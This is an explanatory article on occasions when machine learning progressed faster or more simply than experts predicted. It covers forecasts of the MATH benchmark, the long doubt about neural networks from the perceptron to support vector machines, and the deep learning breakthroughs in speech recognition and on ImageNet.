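# When machine learning progressed faster than experts predicted: neural networks, generative adversarial networks and later cases

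## What does it mean for machine learning to outpace an expert's prediction?

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs learn from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Researchers have several times solved a problem in the field sooner, or by simpler means, than experienced colleagues expected. In 2021, for instance, forecasters expected the best program to solve 12.7% of the problems in a mathematics test called MATH by June 2022. The best program actually solved 50.3%, according to *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) by Jacob Steinhardt, the Berkeley computer scientist who commissioned the forecasts.

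Two older cases are better known. Neural networks, the programs behind nearly all current AI, succeeded after many researchers had doubted them for decades. The generative adversarial network, a method for producing new images by training two neural networks against each other, worked on the night its inventor wrote the first version. Predictions about machine learning have also been too optimistic, with promised systems arriving late or never.

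### How a neural network learns

A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its input numbers by connection strengths called weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function, such as one that replaces negative sums with zero. The result goes to the next layer. For example, a network might take in a photograph as a list of pixel brightnesses, and its last layer might output a score for "cat" and a score for "dog". The weights usually start as random numbers, and training changes them.

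The usual training method is gradient descent. The program makes a prediction and measures the error. It then works out whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the error, and moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers it. The update is new weight = old weight − step size × slope, where the slope is the rate at which the error changes with that weight.

A minimal network might have a single weight *w* and predict *w* × 2 where the right answer is 6. With *w* = 1 it predicts 2, and the squared error is (2 − 6)² = 16. The slope of the error is −16, so a step size of 0.05 raises the weight by 0.8, to 1.8. The prediction is now 3.6 and the squared error is 5.76. Further steps bring *w* towards 3. Training a modern network uses the same procedure with billions of weights and a vast number of examples.

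A low error on those examples doesn't prove much, because a large enough network can overfit, meaning that it fits their accidental details and does badly on anything new. Practitioners therefore divide their data into a training set, which the program learns from, and a test set, which they hold back to check the result. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a textbook by Moritz Hardt and Benjamin Recht, describes this train-test routine as a variant of trial and error. It also notes that the statistical guarantee holds for a fresh test set, but in practice researchers reuse the same one many times. If a team tries a hundred models on one test set and keeps the best, it has indirectly fitted its choice of model to that test set.

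### What a benchmark score measures

A benchmark turns this routine into a public contest. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) lists four components: a problem to learn, a standard dataset split into training and test parts, a scoring rule, and a public ranking. It traces this arrangement to the late 1980s, when DARPA, the American defence research agency, wanted a way to tell whether the projects it funded were making progress. The best published score at a given date is called the state of the art, and most numerical forecasts of AI progress are forecasts of that score.

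For example, in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) collected 12,500 problems from American school competitions, 7,500 for training and 5,000 for testing. A program gets a point if its final answer matches the correct one, allowing for different ways of writing the same number. The best model they tried scored 6.9%. They also gave 20 of the problems to university students, who had an hour and no calculator. A student who disliked mathematics got 8 right, and a three-time gold medallist of the International Mathematical Olympiad got 18.

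A benchmark score is an average over the test examples, used to estimate how the program would do on further examples from the same source. Freiesleben and Zezulka say this estimate is sound if the test data are independent of the model, the examples are independent draws from one distribution, and there are enough of them. MATH has enough examples, since a score near 50% on 5,000 problems has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points. For the student who got 8 out of 20, the standard error is about 11 points, so the human figures are only a rough guide.

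Inferences from a test score are riskier when they go beyond the source of the test's data. The best-studied example is ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Freiesleben and Zezulka recount that when other researchers rebuilt its test set using the original method, models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new pictures, although their ranking stayed the same. On MATH, a correct final answer earns the point even when the working is wrong. So a program can overtake a forecast about a score without having acquired the whole ability the forecasters had in mind. Models can also get close to the maximum score, which leaves little room to measure further progress. Vals AI, a company that tests language models, now lists its version of MATH as an archived benchmark, with the top models above 90%.

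### Sooner, or simpler

Saying that machine learning outpaced an expert's prediction can mean that somebody solved the problem earlier than the expert expected, or that the solution took fewer new ideas, less computing or less hand-built knowledge than the expert thought necessary. Either can happen without the other. A company that spends a hundred times more than anyone foresaw may get a result years early without disproving the expert's view that the problem was hard. In other cases, a simple method turns out to be enough, but only after a long wait.

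The MATH result is a good test of the distinction because Hendrycks and colleagues had published a prediction in 2021 about how progress would be made. Accuracy rose so slowly with model size that, if the trend held, a network would need around 10³⁵ parameters (essentially, weights) to reach 40%. They called that impractical and concluded that progress would take "new algorithmic advancements from the broader research community".

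The 50.3% came from Minerva, a system that Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022), all at Google, describe in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*. They started from PaLM, an existing language model, which is a neural network that has learned from a great mass of text to predict how a passage continues. They trained it further on scientific papers and on web pages full of formulas. Then they had it write out many step-by-step solutions to each problem and took the most common final answer. The procedure helps because there are many ways to get a problem wrong and few ways to get it right. They did this at three sizes:

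| Parameters | PaLM as it was | After further training | With majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1.5% | 14.1% | 25.4% |
| 62 billion | 4.4% | 27.6% | 43.4% |
| 540 billion | 8.8% | 33.6% | 50.3% |

The first column of scores supports Hendrycks and colleagues' view that increasing size alone improves results slowly, since a model more than sixty times larger scored only about seven points higher. But the 62-billion-parameter version passed 40% with roughly 10²⁴ times fewer parameters than their extrapolation called for. Whether it did so through "new algorithmic advancements" is debatable. The training method was still gradient descent, and the largest single gain came from a better choice of training text. On the other hand, voting over written-out solutions was a recent idea, and in 2021 Hendrycks and colleagues had found that their models did worse when they wrote out the steps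 before answering.

The result clearly came sooner than predicted, but the method was only partly simpler. The added ideas were simple, yet they relied on a 540-billion-parameter model that Google had already paid to train, and the record score took 64 attempts at every problem.

### Four kinds of record

The strength of a claim that machine learning outpaced an expert's prediction depends on what record of the prediction survives. The weakest record is a doubt that somebody recalls afterwards. It has no fixed wording and usually no date or threshold, and the people who retell such doubts tend to pick the ones that proved wrong. In 2022, Steinhardt believed that AI experts had underestimated progress even more than professional forecasters had, based on expert views he had heard in informal hallway conversations. A year later he could compare forecasts that experts had formally registered,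 and they looked better than those of the generalist forecasters. He grants that experts who bother to register a forecast may be more likely to be right.

Dated public statements in a paper, book or blog post are much better evidence, since anyone can check the wording. The wording may still be vague. "New algorithmic advancements" has no agreed test, and the sentence gives no deadline. Even a careful forecaster runs into this problem. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* reviews predictions made that January, including one that AI systems would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. By the middle of the year, the blogger thought this prediction had clearly failed, but later found the result more ambiguous.

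Surveys put the same question to many people, so they include the views of ordinary researchers as well as those who are often quoted. If a question specifies a date and a number, people can check the answers later. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* does this for a survey about that year. However, the people who choose to reply may not represent the field, and they may give their answers little thought. Many questions also concern events decades away, so nobody can check those answers yet.

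In a scored forecast, the forecaster records a probability in advance, and a rule fixed beforehand decides the outcome. The largest set of these forecasts on long-term risks comes from a 2022 tournament held by the Forecasting Research Institute, which reviews it in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The 169 participants included specialists and superforecasters (generalists with a strong measured record), and 38 of the near-term questions had resolved by mid-2025. Scored forecasts are the best evidence available, but their value depends on the rule. Soon after Steinhardt's 2023 question closed, a system that could run its own computer code reached 84.3% on MATH, and his readers argued over whether such results should count. He had in mind a rule that excluded calculators, as the original competitions do, and under that rule the best score at closing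 was 69.6%.

### Reading a probability forecast

A scored forecast usually assigns probabilities to a range of possible results. Suppose a forecaster is asked in January to predict the best score on some test in December, and she gives 20% as the 5th percentile, 28% as the 25th, 35% as the 50th, 44% as the 75th and 60% as the 95th. A percentile is the value below which she places that share of the probability, so she thinks there is one chance in twenty that the score will be under 20%, and one in twenty that it will be over 60%. The 50th percentile is the median, and she thinks the score is equally likely to fall above or below it. The range from 20% to 60% is her 90% credible interval, which she thinks has nine chances in ten of containing the result.

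If the December score is 41%, it is six points above her median but only at about her 67th percentile, so her forecast was not a bad one. Similarly, the 2023 scores on MATH and on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, fell at the 41st and 66th percentiles of Steinhardt's own forecasts. Comparing only a median with a result, such as 12.7% with 50.3%, is therefore incomplete, because a forecaster with that median and a very wide interval could still have given the result a reasonable probability. The 2021 forecasters had a narrower interval, and the result landed far out in the upper tail. This is a common mistake, and Steinhardt thinks most novices underestimate how wide a 95% interval has to be.

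Now suppose the December score is 62%, above her 95th percentile. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster, whose stated chances match the real frequencies, will see such a result about once in twenty questions. If a hundred calibrated forecasters each answer one question, about five will seem to have forecast badly.

Rough arithmetic shows how much one such miss should count. Suppose one forecaster in ten is poor, and poor forecasters see results above their 95th percentile 20% of the time instead of 5%. After one miss, the chance that a forecaster is poor rises from 10% to about 31%, so she is still probably good. After three such misses on three separate questions, it is about 88%. A calibrated forecaster would miss all three this way once in 8,000 tries.

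The figure of 8,000 depends on the questions being independent, and in AI they often aren't. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, language models beat expectations in the 2022 tournament on three benchmarks: MATH, MMLU and a reading test called QuALITY. A single advance in language models lifts scores on all three tests, so the three results count as fewer than three separate pieces of evidence, and in the extreme case as little more than one.

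Finding out whether forecasters lean in one direction requires many questions on different subjects, and even then the answer may be unclear. A review on the website of the foundation Open Philanthropy examines AI forecasts from Metaculus, a public forecasting site. It cites a July 2021 analysis of 64 resolved questions, which found weak and ultimately inconclusive evidence of a bias towards faster progress.

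## Why did most researchers expect neural networks to fail?

From the mid-1960s until about 2010, except for some years after 1986, most researchers in artificial intelligence thought neural networks were a poor way to build intelligent machines. In the 1960s nobody knew how to train a network with more than one layer of adjustable weights. In the 1990s rival learning methods often did as well or better with less effort. These were good reasons for doubt, but many people drew broader conclusions than the evidence supported. The record of researchers' views consists of printed statements, publication counts and interviews given decades later.

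### The perceptron

In July 1958 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt and his funder, the US Office of Naval Research, presented a machine called the perceptron to the press in Washington. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran 1991), a doctoral thesis that draws on interviews with many of the people involved, describes the version that Rosenblatt's team later built. A 20 by 20 grid of light sensors fed 512 "association units" through fixed connections. These fed eight output units through connections whose weights training could change. Each output unit was a threshold unit, meaning that it added up its weighted inputs and fired if the sum exceeded a set value.

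For the press, Rosenblatt simulated the perceptron on an IBM computer. The simulation received 100 images of a square, placed at random on the left or the right, and identified the correct side 97 times. The New York Times reported that the Navy expected the machine to walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence. A second article in the newspaper attributed other predictions to Rosenblatt, including that later perceptrons would recognise people and call out their names.

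The demonstration showed much less than that. The perceptron classified images by how much they overlapped on the sensors, so it could tell left from right. It couldn't have sorted triangles from squares of the same size if both appeared on either side at random. Rosenblatt admitted this weakness in print, and his 1962 book lists fifteen open problems, including how to train networks with several adjustable layers and how to tell a figure from its background. He also complained that the newspapers had behaved like "a pack of happy bloodhounds". Olazaran cites these passages to dispute the common story that Rosenblatt caused the backlash by overselling the perceptron. They are only a partial defense, because Rosenblatt also wrote in 1959 that the perceptron was the first machine "capable of having original ideas".

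Rosenblatt did have one strong mathematical result. If any setting of the weights sorts all the examples correctly, his training rule will find one after a finite number of corrections. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), later recalled that he hadn't believed this at first. Once he accepted it, he began to worry about tasks for which no such setting exists.

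### Exclusive-or

The simplest of these tasks is exclusive-or, where the output should be 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. Take a threshold unit with inputs x₁ and x₂, weights w₁ and w₂, and threshold t, which fires when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ > t. To compute exclusive-or it has to meet four conditions:

| x₁ | x₂ | Required output | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 ≤ t |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | w₁ > t |
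| 0 | 1 | 1 | w₂ > t |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | w₁ + w₂ ≤ t |

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ > 2t. The top row requires that t is not negative, so 2t is at least t, and therefore w₁ + w₂ > t. This contradicts the bottom row. No choice of weights and threshold works, so training cannot find one.

One extra unit between the inputs and the output solves the problem. This "hidden" unit receives both inputs with weights of 1 and has a threshold of 1.5, so it fires only when both inputs are 1. The output unit receives the two inputs with weights of 1 and the hidden unit with a weight of −2, and its threshold is 0.5. When one input is on, the sum is 1 and the output unit fires. When both are on, the sum is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 and it does not fire.

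Researchers knew this by 1961. In a review from that year, cited by Olazaran, J. K. Hawkins used exclusive-or to illustrate the limits of a single layer and pointed out that networks with more layers can compute any logical function. The obstacle, Hawkins wrote, was that nobody had found a general rule for training the intermediate, or hidden, units. Training examples give the right answer for an output unit, so the program can shift the weights towards it, but they give no right answer for a hidden unit.

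### The groups that gave up first

This obstacle led two of the three main American neural network groups to stop before the best-known attack on the field was published. At Stanford University, Bernard Widrow and his students had a good learning rule for a single layer. In 1962 Widrow reported a two-layer procedure that worked in small experiments, with three units in the first layer and one in the second, but it came with no guarantee. He told Olazaran that his group "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded" in finding a general rule. Meanwhile the single-layer rule was working well in adaptive antennas, and other engineers soon used it in telephone equipment, so he moved to that kind of work.

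The group at the Stanford Research Institute had built a neural network machine called Minos. Nils Nilsson, a member of the group, wrote in a 1965 book that no one knew an efficient way to train all the layers of such a machine. As their funding ran out, the researchers hired a former student of Minsky's to teach them LISP, the main programming language of AI, and started building a robot. Nilsson recalled thinking that neural networks might be useful one day, but "we had reached pretty much as far as we could go".

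The interviews date from about 1989, so the interviewees may have misremembered their motives from the 1960s. But Widrow's and Nilsson's publications from the time confirm the technical problem. Their pessimism is also better evidence than the critics' pessimism, because they had spent years trying to make neural networks work.

### What Minsky and Papert proved

The best-known attack on neural networks was *Perceptrons* (Minsky and Papert, 1969). Minsky had built a neural network as a student in 1951, and his quarrels with Rosenblatt at conferences were famous. He and the mathematician Seymour Papert began working on the book's research in about 1963, partly because they thought perceptron research was a waste of money. Papert (1988) wrote that he was not a neutral observer, and Olazaran quotes him as admitting to "some hostility" behind the research.

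Minsky and Papert's theorems concern perceptrons with one layer of adjustable weights, in which each association unit receives input from only a small part of the image. Without that restriction, a single unit could receive the whole image and do the entire task by itself. They called the largest number of image points that any association unit receives input from the "order" of the perceptron. They proved that parity, the task of deciding whether the number of dark points is odd or even, requires at least one unit that receives input from every point. For an image of two points, parity is exclusive-or. They also proved that deciding whether all the dark points form one connected piece requires an order that grows without limit as the image grows.

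In one of their arguments about connectedness, each association unit sees only a small disc, and the figure is so long that no unit sees both ends. The figure is in two pieces. A certain change at the left end would join them, and so would a certain change at the right end, but making both changes would leave two pieces again. To classify the figures correctly, the perceptron needs a weighted sum at or below the threshold for the original figure, and each change alone has to push the sum above it. The left change affects only the units near the left end, and the right change affects only those near the right end. When both changes are made, the two increases therefore add up, and the perceptron wrongly classifies the figure as connected. This is the exclusive-or contradiction again, with the two ends of the figure as the inputs.

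Minsky and Papert pointed out that an ordinary computer program can do both tasks easily. David Block, a mathematician who had worked with Rosenblatt, accepted the theorems but questioned their importance. In his 1970 review he observed that people can't see at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd or even number of dots, or which of two patterns on the book's cover is connected. He saw the single-layer perceptron as only a first step. Widrow told Olazaran that the theorems were "pretty much irrelevant" because his group had been studying more complicated networks. But the group had not found a general way to train them, so the limits of a single layer mattered more than he suggested.

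Minsky and Papert gave an "intuitive judgement" that extending the perceptron to several adjustable layers would be "sterile", but they proved nothing about such networks. They called it an important research problem to confirm or reject that judgement, and allowed that somebody might discover a powerful convergence theorem for multilayer networks.

Many readers took the book as a proof against neural networks in general. Papert later complained that AI researchers had used it to show "that neural nets were universally bad". In 1981, Minsky told an interviewer that there had been several thousand papers on perceptrons and "our book put a stop to those". The departures at Stanford came before the book, so it can't have caused them, but it probably discouraged newcomers and gave those who had left a reason to stay away.

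### The rival that was working

By the mid-1960s, researchers also had an attractive alternative in symbolic AI. It represents knowledge as statements and rules, such as "if there is a fever, look for an infection", and solves problems by searching through their consequences. The opposing approach, based on neural networks, is called connectionism. In 1968 Minsky argued that symbolic programs solved much harder problems because programmers gave them suitable methods and facts at the start, whereas a neural network had to learn everything from scratch. He proposed setting learning aside until researchers better understood how to represent knowledge. This was sensible when computers had little memory and hardly any data to learn from.

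Scepticism about neural networks also affected what got published, as two documented exclusions show. In their 1963 collection *Computers and Thought*, the most important anthology of early AI, Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman said they favoured the symbolic approach. They found the progress of neural networks "barely discernible" and left out papers on them. In 1973 the organisers of the main AI conference decided not to accept papers on pattern recognition, the subject most neural network researchers had worked on.

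Symbolic AI also had better access to money and machines. Olazaran cites the historian James Fleck, who found that ARPA (now DARPA) provided about 75% of American AI funding in the ten years from 1964. It preferred to concentrate this money in a few centres, where the leading symbolic researchers worked. The Stanford Research Institute group didn't get a computer for simulating its networks until 1964, late in the project.

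In *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (1996), Olazaran concludes that social processes settled the controversy, and that the technical evidence didn't compel researchers to abandon neural networks. He adds that the official history, in which Minsky and Papert showed that the approach had to be abandoned, grew out of symbolic AI's need for legitimacy. His thesis starts from the principle that the end of a controversy determines which side counts as technically superior, so technical superiority can't explain why it ended that way. This rules out the simplest explanation, that neural network research was stuck, although his own interviews suggest that it was. He is more convincing on how researchers went from the limits of single-layer networks to the conclusion that neural networks were a dead end. No proof supported that conclusion, but the success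 of symbolic AI made it easy to accept.

### What happened to Rosenblatt's funding

Rosenblatt kept working on a perceptron named Tobermory, which he hoped would see, hear and speak, until he died in a boating accident in 1971. Accounts of his funding conflict. Marvin Denicoff, who managed research money at the Office of Naval Research, told Olazaran that the office could offer about $40,000 or $50,000, while ARPA could give hundreds of thousands or even millions. Recalling this some twenty years later, Denicoff was sure that Rosenblatt had failed to attract larger sums well before *Perceptrons* came out.

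Richard O'Brien, who headed the biology division at Cornell University, where Rosenblatt worked, gave a different account at a memorial event in 1971. He said Rosenblatt had received hundreds of thousands of dollars a year until the Mansfield Amendment, a provision in the 1970 defence budget that required research to serve a military need. The Congressional Record printed the speech that year, so his account is much closer to the events, although memorial speeches can be inaccurate. The two men disagree about the amounts and the timing, but neither blamed the book. Olazaran could not establish when the support ended.

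Military funders supported both camps early on. The Office of Naval Research had also funded Minsky's early work, according to an article in Communications of the ACM. In the early 1970s, almost every part of AI that depended on the US government lost much of its funding, according to The Open University. Symbolic AI recovered sooner because it had far more researchers and institutions.

### How large was the symbolic majority?

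Cardon, Cointet and Mazières (2018), in *Neurons spike back*, measured the split with data from the Web of Science, a large index of scientific publications. They collected 27,656 publications that mention "artificial intelligence" and mapped the 100 most cited authors, linking those that the same publications often cite. The map divides into one community with Minsky and the other founders of symbolic AI, and a second with the leading neural network researchers and people who developed other statistical learning methods.

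They then used keywords to build two larger collections. The symbolic one has 65,522 publications, found with terms such as "expert system" and "Prolog" (a programming language for logic). The connectionist one has 106,278, found with terms such as "perceptron" and "deep learning". Adjusted for the growth of science as a whole, citations were higher for connectionist work in the early years, for symbolic work from the mid-1960s to the early 1990s, and for connectionist work again from the mid-1990s. Citations are only indirect evidence of what people expected, but the symbolic side's lead of about twenty-five years fits the view that most researchers had given up on neural networks.

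Most of the people who kept working on neural networks in the 1970s had aims other than building intelligent machines. Olazaran's list includes Christoph von der Malsburg, David Willshaw, Teuvo Kohonen and Geoffrey Hinton in Europe, Stephen Grossberg and James Anderson in the United States, and Kunihiko Fukushima and Shun-ichi Amari in Japan. Many of them wanted to understand the brain or human memory. Von der Malsburg and Willshaw, for example, modelled how nerve connections arrange themselves into maps. Neural networks were an obvious tool for these questions, regardless of what AI researchers thought of them.

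### Backpropagation and the revival of 1986

In 1979 Hinton and Anderson organised a meeting in La Jolla, California, which led to a research group of biologists, physicists and computer scientists. In 1986 the group published two volumes called *Parallel Distributed Processing*. Cardon and colleagues say the group chose that name to avoid the bad reputation of "connectionism". That year David Rumelhart, Hinton and a colleague also published a paper on backpropagation, the method for training hidden units that researchers had lacked in the 1960s.

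Backpropagation replaces the all-or-nothing threshold with a smooth curve, so that a small change in a weight makes a small change in the output. The program measures the error at the output and works backwards through the connections to calculate how each hidden unit affected that error. It then uses gradient descent to adjust the weights in every layer at once. In the exclusive-or network above, the hidden unit feeds the output unit with a weight of −2, so more activity in the hidden unit lowers the output. If the output is too high, the program changes the hidden unit's incoming weights to make it more active.

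Seppo Linnainmaa had formulated backpropagation in 1970, a year after *Perceptrons*, and Paul Werbos and Yann LeCun also reached it before the 1986 paper. The method refuted the judgement that adding layers would be sterile, but it didn't provide the theorem that Minsky and Papert had asked for, because a network trained this way may settle on weights that are not the best possible.

In 1989, LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs trained a network with several layers to read handwritten postal codes, and banks later used such networks to read the amounts on cheques.

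### Support vector machines

The revival didn't last, and neural network research "died again", as Léon Bottou (2017) wrote in his *Foreword* to a reissue of *Perceptrons*. The new rival from within machine learning was the support vector machine, introduced in 1992. It separates two classes of examples by the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. Its training problem is convex, so the program can always find the best solution without getting stuck on a worse one. It also worked very well on the small datasets that most laboratories had.

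Cardon and colleagues describe 1995 to 2007 as a period of rejected papers, scarce support and limited results. Their evidence for the rejections is mainly recollections from three anonymous interviews with French researchers who took part in the later revival. One, who works on computer vision, says that anyone using a neural network "couldn't publish a paper" until 2010. He remembers that a leading vision conference rejected LeCun's work, and that colleagues had to make an effort to eat with LeCun when he visited. Another complains of reviewers who objected only that neural networks "aren't convex". People who were eventually right may be tempted to exaggerate how badly others treated them. The claim that nobody could publish is certainly too strong, since connectionist work regained its lead in citations during these years. But the citation data don't show how neural networks fared against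 support vector machines, which are in neither keyword list.

The same vision researcher also supports the doubters. "Nobody could get those machines to work," he says of the period, adding that perhaps five laboratories in the world knew how. When LeCun presented a network with ten layers, it performed no better than the previous one, and he replied that there wasn't enough data. This account is more believable than a critic's would be because the researcher later joined the revival. Although ridiculing neural networks was unreasonable, choosing a support vector machine instead was reasonable. In 2000, a researcher with a few thousand examples and an ordinary computer could predictably get a good result from a support vector machine, while a neural network took more skill and often gave no advantage.

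A small group around Hinton, LeCun and Yoshua Bengio kept working on neural networks, with support from the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research. Hinton continued partly because he thought symbolic AI had made "a huge mistake" about the mind. He believed that a thought is a large pattern of neural activity, which a computer can store as a long list of numbers. LeCun and Bengio argued in 2007 that networks with many layers would handle large datasets better than support vector machines. That year, after the leading machine learning conference rejected their papers, the group held its own meeting at a Vancouver hotel, where LeCun gave a talk titled "Who Is Afraid of Non-convex Loss Functions?"

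## How did neural networks prove the doubters wrong?

Neural networks proved the doubters wrong by beating established systems on tests the doubters used. They did so in speech recognition between 2009 and 2012, in image recognition in 2012, and in machine translation between 2014 and 2016. Specialists had designed the many parts of the older systems separately, and researchers replaced more and more of these parts with networks trained by backpropagation.

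### Speech recognition

The standard speech recogniser of the 2000s had two main parts, which Hinton, Deng and colleagues (2012) describe in *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition*. A hidden Markov model handled timing by treating speech as a sequence of states, roughly fragments of sounds, with a probability of moving from each state to the next. A Gaussian mixture model scored how well each state fitted a short slice of the recording, using a blend of bell curves to describe the state's typical sound.

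In 2009 Hinton's group in Toronto used graphics processors, chips that Nvidia had developed for video games, to train a neural network to recognise speech. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* repeats Hinton's account to the New Yorker that the quality of the results surprised even him, and that he told a thousand machine learning researchers at a conference to buy Nvidia cards. He said he then asked Nvidia for a free card, but the company refused.

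Researchers at Microsoft soon tried the method on telephone calls. Seide, Li and Yu (2011), in *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks*, kept the hidden Markov model and replaced the Gaussian mixtures with a deep network (one with many layers). The share of words the system got wrong fell by about a third, from 27.4% to 18.5%. In a follow-up paper, Seide, Li and colleagues (2011) report training on more than 300 hours of calls and using up to nine hidden layers. The comparison covers only systems that go through a recording once and don't adapt to the speaker, so older methods may have been able to do better than 27.4%.

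In a first step called pre-training, each layer of these networks learned patterns in untranscribed recordings. Backpropagation then adjusted all the layers using transcribed speech. In *Context-Dependent Pre-Trained Deep Neural Networks for LVSR*, Dahl et al. (2011) credit an early success with pre-training for the renewed interest in deeper networks.

By November 2012, four research groups, from the University of Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM, had written a joint review. In it, Hinton and colleagues reported that deep networks beat Gaussian mixtures on a variety of speech benchmarks, sometimes by a large margin. They were describing their own successes, but they worked for competing organisations and had reached the same result.

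### A dataset that seemed too large

The best-known success came in computer vision and depended on ImageNet, a dataset that Fei-Fei Li started at Princeton in 2007 without neural networks in mind. Her previous dataset had about 9,000 pictures in 101 categories, and she wanted one that covered every kind of object people commonly meet. A mentor told her she had taken the idea "way too far". She and her student Jia Deng calculated that undergraduates would need more than 18 years to choose and label the pictures. Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, cut this to two years, according to Understanding AI.

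In 2010 Li turned part of ImageNet into an annual contest. Teams received about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 categories, and their programs had to name the main object in new photographs. The usual score was top-5 error, the percentage of test photographs for which the right category was not among the program's five best guesses. Random guessing would give a top-5 error of 99.5%.

Support vector machines won in 2010 and 2011, and the second winner barely improved on the first. Li began to wonder whether the critics had been right about ImageNet. In 2012 a team called SuperVision, consisting of Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, entered the contest's first deep neural network. The official results from ImageNet (2012) include these scores, with the best entry from each rival team:

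| Team | How the program described a picture | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| SuperVision, with extra training pictures | Learned by the network | 15.3% |
| SuperVision, supplied pictures only | Learned by the network | 16.4% |
| ISI (Tokyo) | Hand-designed features | 26.2% |
| Oxford | Hand-designed features | 27.0% |
| XRCE/INRIA | Hand-designed features | 27.1% |
| Amsterdam | Hand-designed features | 29.6% |
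| LEAR-XRCE | Hand-designed features | 34.5% |

The Oxford entry was typical of the rivals. For thousands of small patches in each picture, the program computed colour statistics and a descriptor called SIFT, which records how strongly the brightness changes in each direction. It turned each kind of measurement into a list of about 135,000 numbers and joined the two lists. For each category, a support vector machine then learned to use these numbers to recognise pictures in that category. Only this last stage learned from the category labels, since people had designed the descriptors years earlier.

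The three best rival teams finished within a percentage point of each other, and SuperVision was almost ten points ahead of them even without extra training pictures. With so many test pictures, chance could account for only a small fraction of a point. In ImageNet's later analysis, SuperVision beat the rival team ISI on nearly all the categories, so its lead did not come from a few easy subjects.

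AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* (AlexNet is the network's later nickname) compares this jump with the earlier rate of improvement. The jump equals three years of progress when measured by the error rate, and six years when measured by its reciprocal, which gives more weight to improvements when few errors remain. The earlier trend is hardly more than a guess, because the contest had run only twice before. Even six years is well short of the decade that people sometimes claim.

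### How the network worked

*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes a network with 60 million weights in eight layers. Its input was the red, green and blue brightness of every pixel in a 224-by-224-pixel picture. The first five layers were convolutional: each unit takes input from a small region, and units for different regions share the same weights, so a network that learns to detect a vertical edge in one corner can detect it everywhere.

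Sharing weights greatly reduces the number a network needs. The first layer had 96 filters, each covering 11 by 11 pixels in three colours, so it needed 96 × 11 × 11 × 3 = 34,848 weights. Connecting each of the layer's 290,400 units separately to all 150,528 input numbers would have taken about 44 billion weights. After the convolutional layers came three ordinary layers, in which every unit receives input from the whole previous layer. The last of these produced a probability for each of the 1,000 categories.

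Krizhevsky and his colleagues trained the network by gradient descent, starting from random weights. They used two Nvidia GTX 580 gaming cards with 3 gigabytes of memory each. A graphics processor suits a neural network because it does many simple calculations at once, so it can compute the outputs of all the units in a layer together. The network didn't fit on one card, so the team put half the units on each and had the cards exchange results only at certain layers. Training took five to six days and went through the 1.2 million pictures about 90 times.

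The units were rectified linear units, which output zero for a negative sum and leave a positive sum unchanged. Earlier networks mostly used an S-shaped curve such as the hyperbolic tangent, which flattens out for large sums. At a sum of 3 its slope is about 0.01, so gradient descent hardly changes the weights feeding into that unit. A rectified linear unit has a slope of 1 there. In a test on a smaller set of pictures, Krizhevsky and colleagues found that a network with rectified linear units reached a given training error six times faster than one with hyperbolic tangent units.

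The team also had to prevent overfitting, since the network had fifty weights for every training picture. They trained it on random patches of each picture and mirrored half of them, which gave 2,048 slightly different versions of every photograph. They also used a new technique called dropout, which switches off each unit in two of the last layers with a probability of one half each time the network processes a picture. A unit can't rely on particular other units being present, so it has to learn something useful in many combinations. Without dropout, the network overfitted substantially.

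A single network of this design had a top-5 error of 18.2% on the 2012 contest's pictures. Averaging the predictions of five networks reduced this to 16.4%. The team reached the winning 15.3% by adding two networks that they had first trained on all of ImageNet, about 15 million pictures.

### What the vision researchers had said, and how they reacted

In a prologue to the 2017 reprint of their paper, Krizhevsky and colleagues write that most vision researchers had assumed a network would never learn to classify objects in natural images from labelled examples alone. They add that a leading conference had rejected LeCun's work because a neural network gave no insight into how to design a vision system. But they wrote this account of their opponents five years after winning the contest, and they quote no dated forecast that a neural network would fail on ImageNet.

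One sceptic, a prominent vision researcher, later recalled telling Hinton that he would have to get results on the real-world datasets the field used. Neural networks had done well on small image collections, but vision researchers considered those toys. The challenge is known only from this recollection, but it was a fair test, and Hinton's team passed it. It was also more reasonable than the "never" in the prologue, because evidence could settle it.

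Krizhevsky presented the results in Florence in October 2012, at a workshop of the European Conference on Computer Vision. Li had planned to stay at home with her baby, but flew over from California when she saw the scores. She reacted with disbelief at first, because she and her colleagues had thought of the neural network as a "dusty artifact". According to the journalist Cade Metz, cited by Understanding AI, LeCun stood up after the talk and called the result an unequivocal turning point for computer vision.

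In 2018, an anonymous vision researcher recalled to Cardon and colleagues that the leading figures of the field had protested that the method couldn't work for other tasks. In his account, Krizhevsky didn't understand a question about what happens if the object moves, so LeCun answered it for him. Li then asked LeCun whether these models were really so different from the ones he had invented in the 1980s, and LeCun replied that they were "exactly the same" and had won all the competitions.

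The details of the researcher's story aren't reliable. He gives the network 100 million weights and an error of 17%, which is its score on the 2010 test pictures, not the 2012 ones. He also likens Krizhevsky to a 17-year-old who knew nothing about the field, although Krizhevsky had finished a master's thesis on learning from images three years earlier. LeCun's reply may therefore not be word for word, but it agrees with what is known about the network's design.

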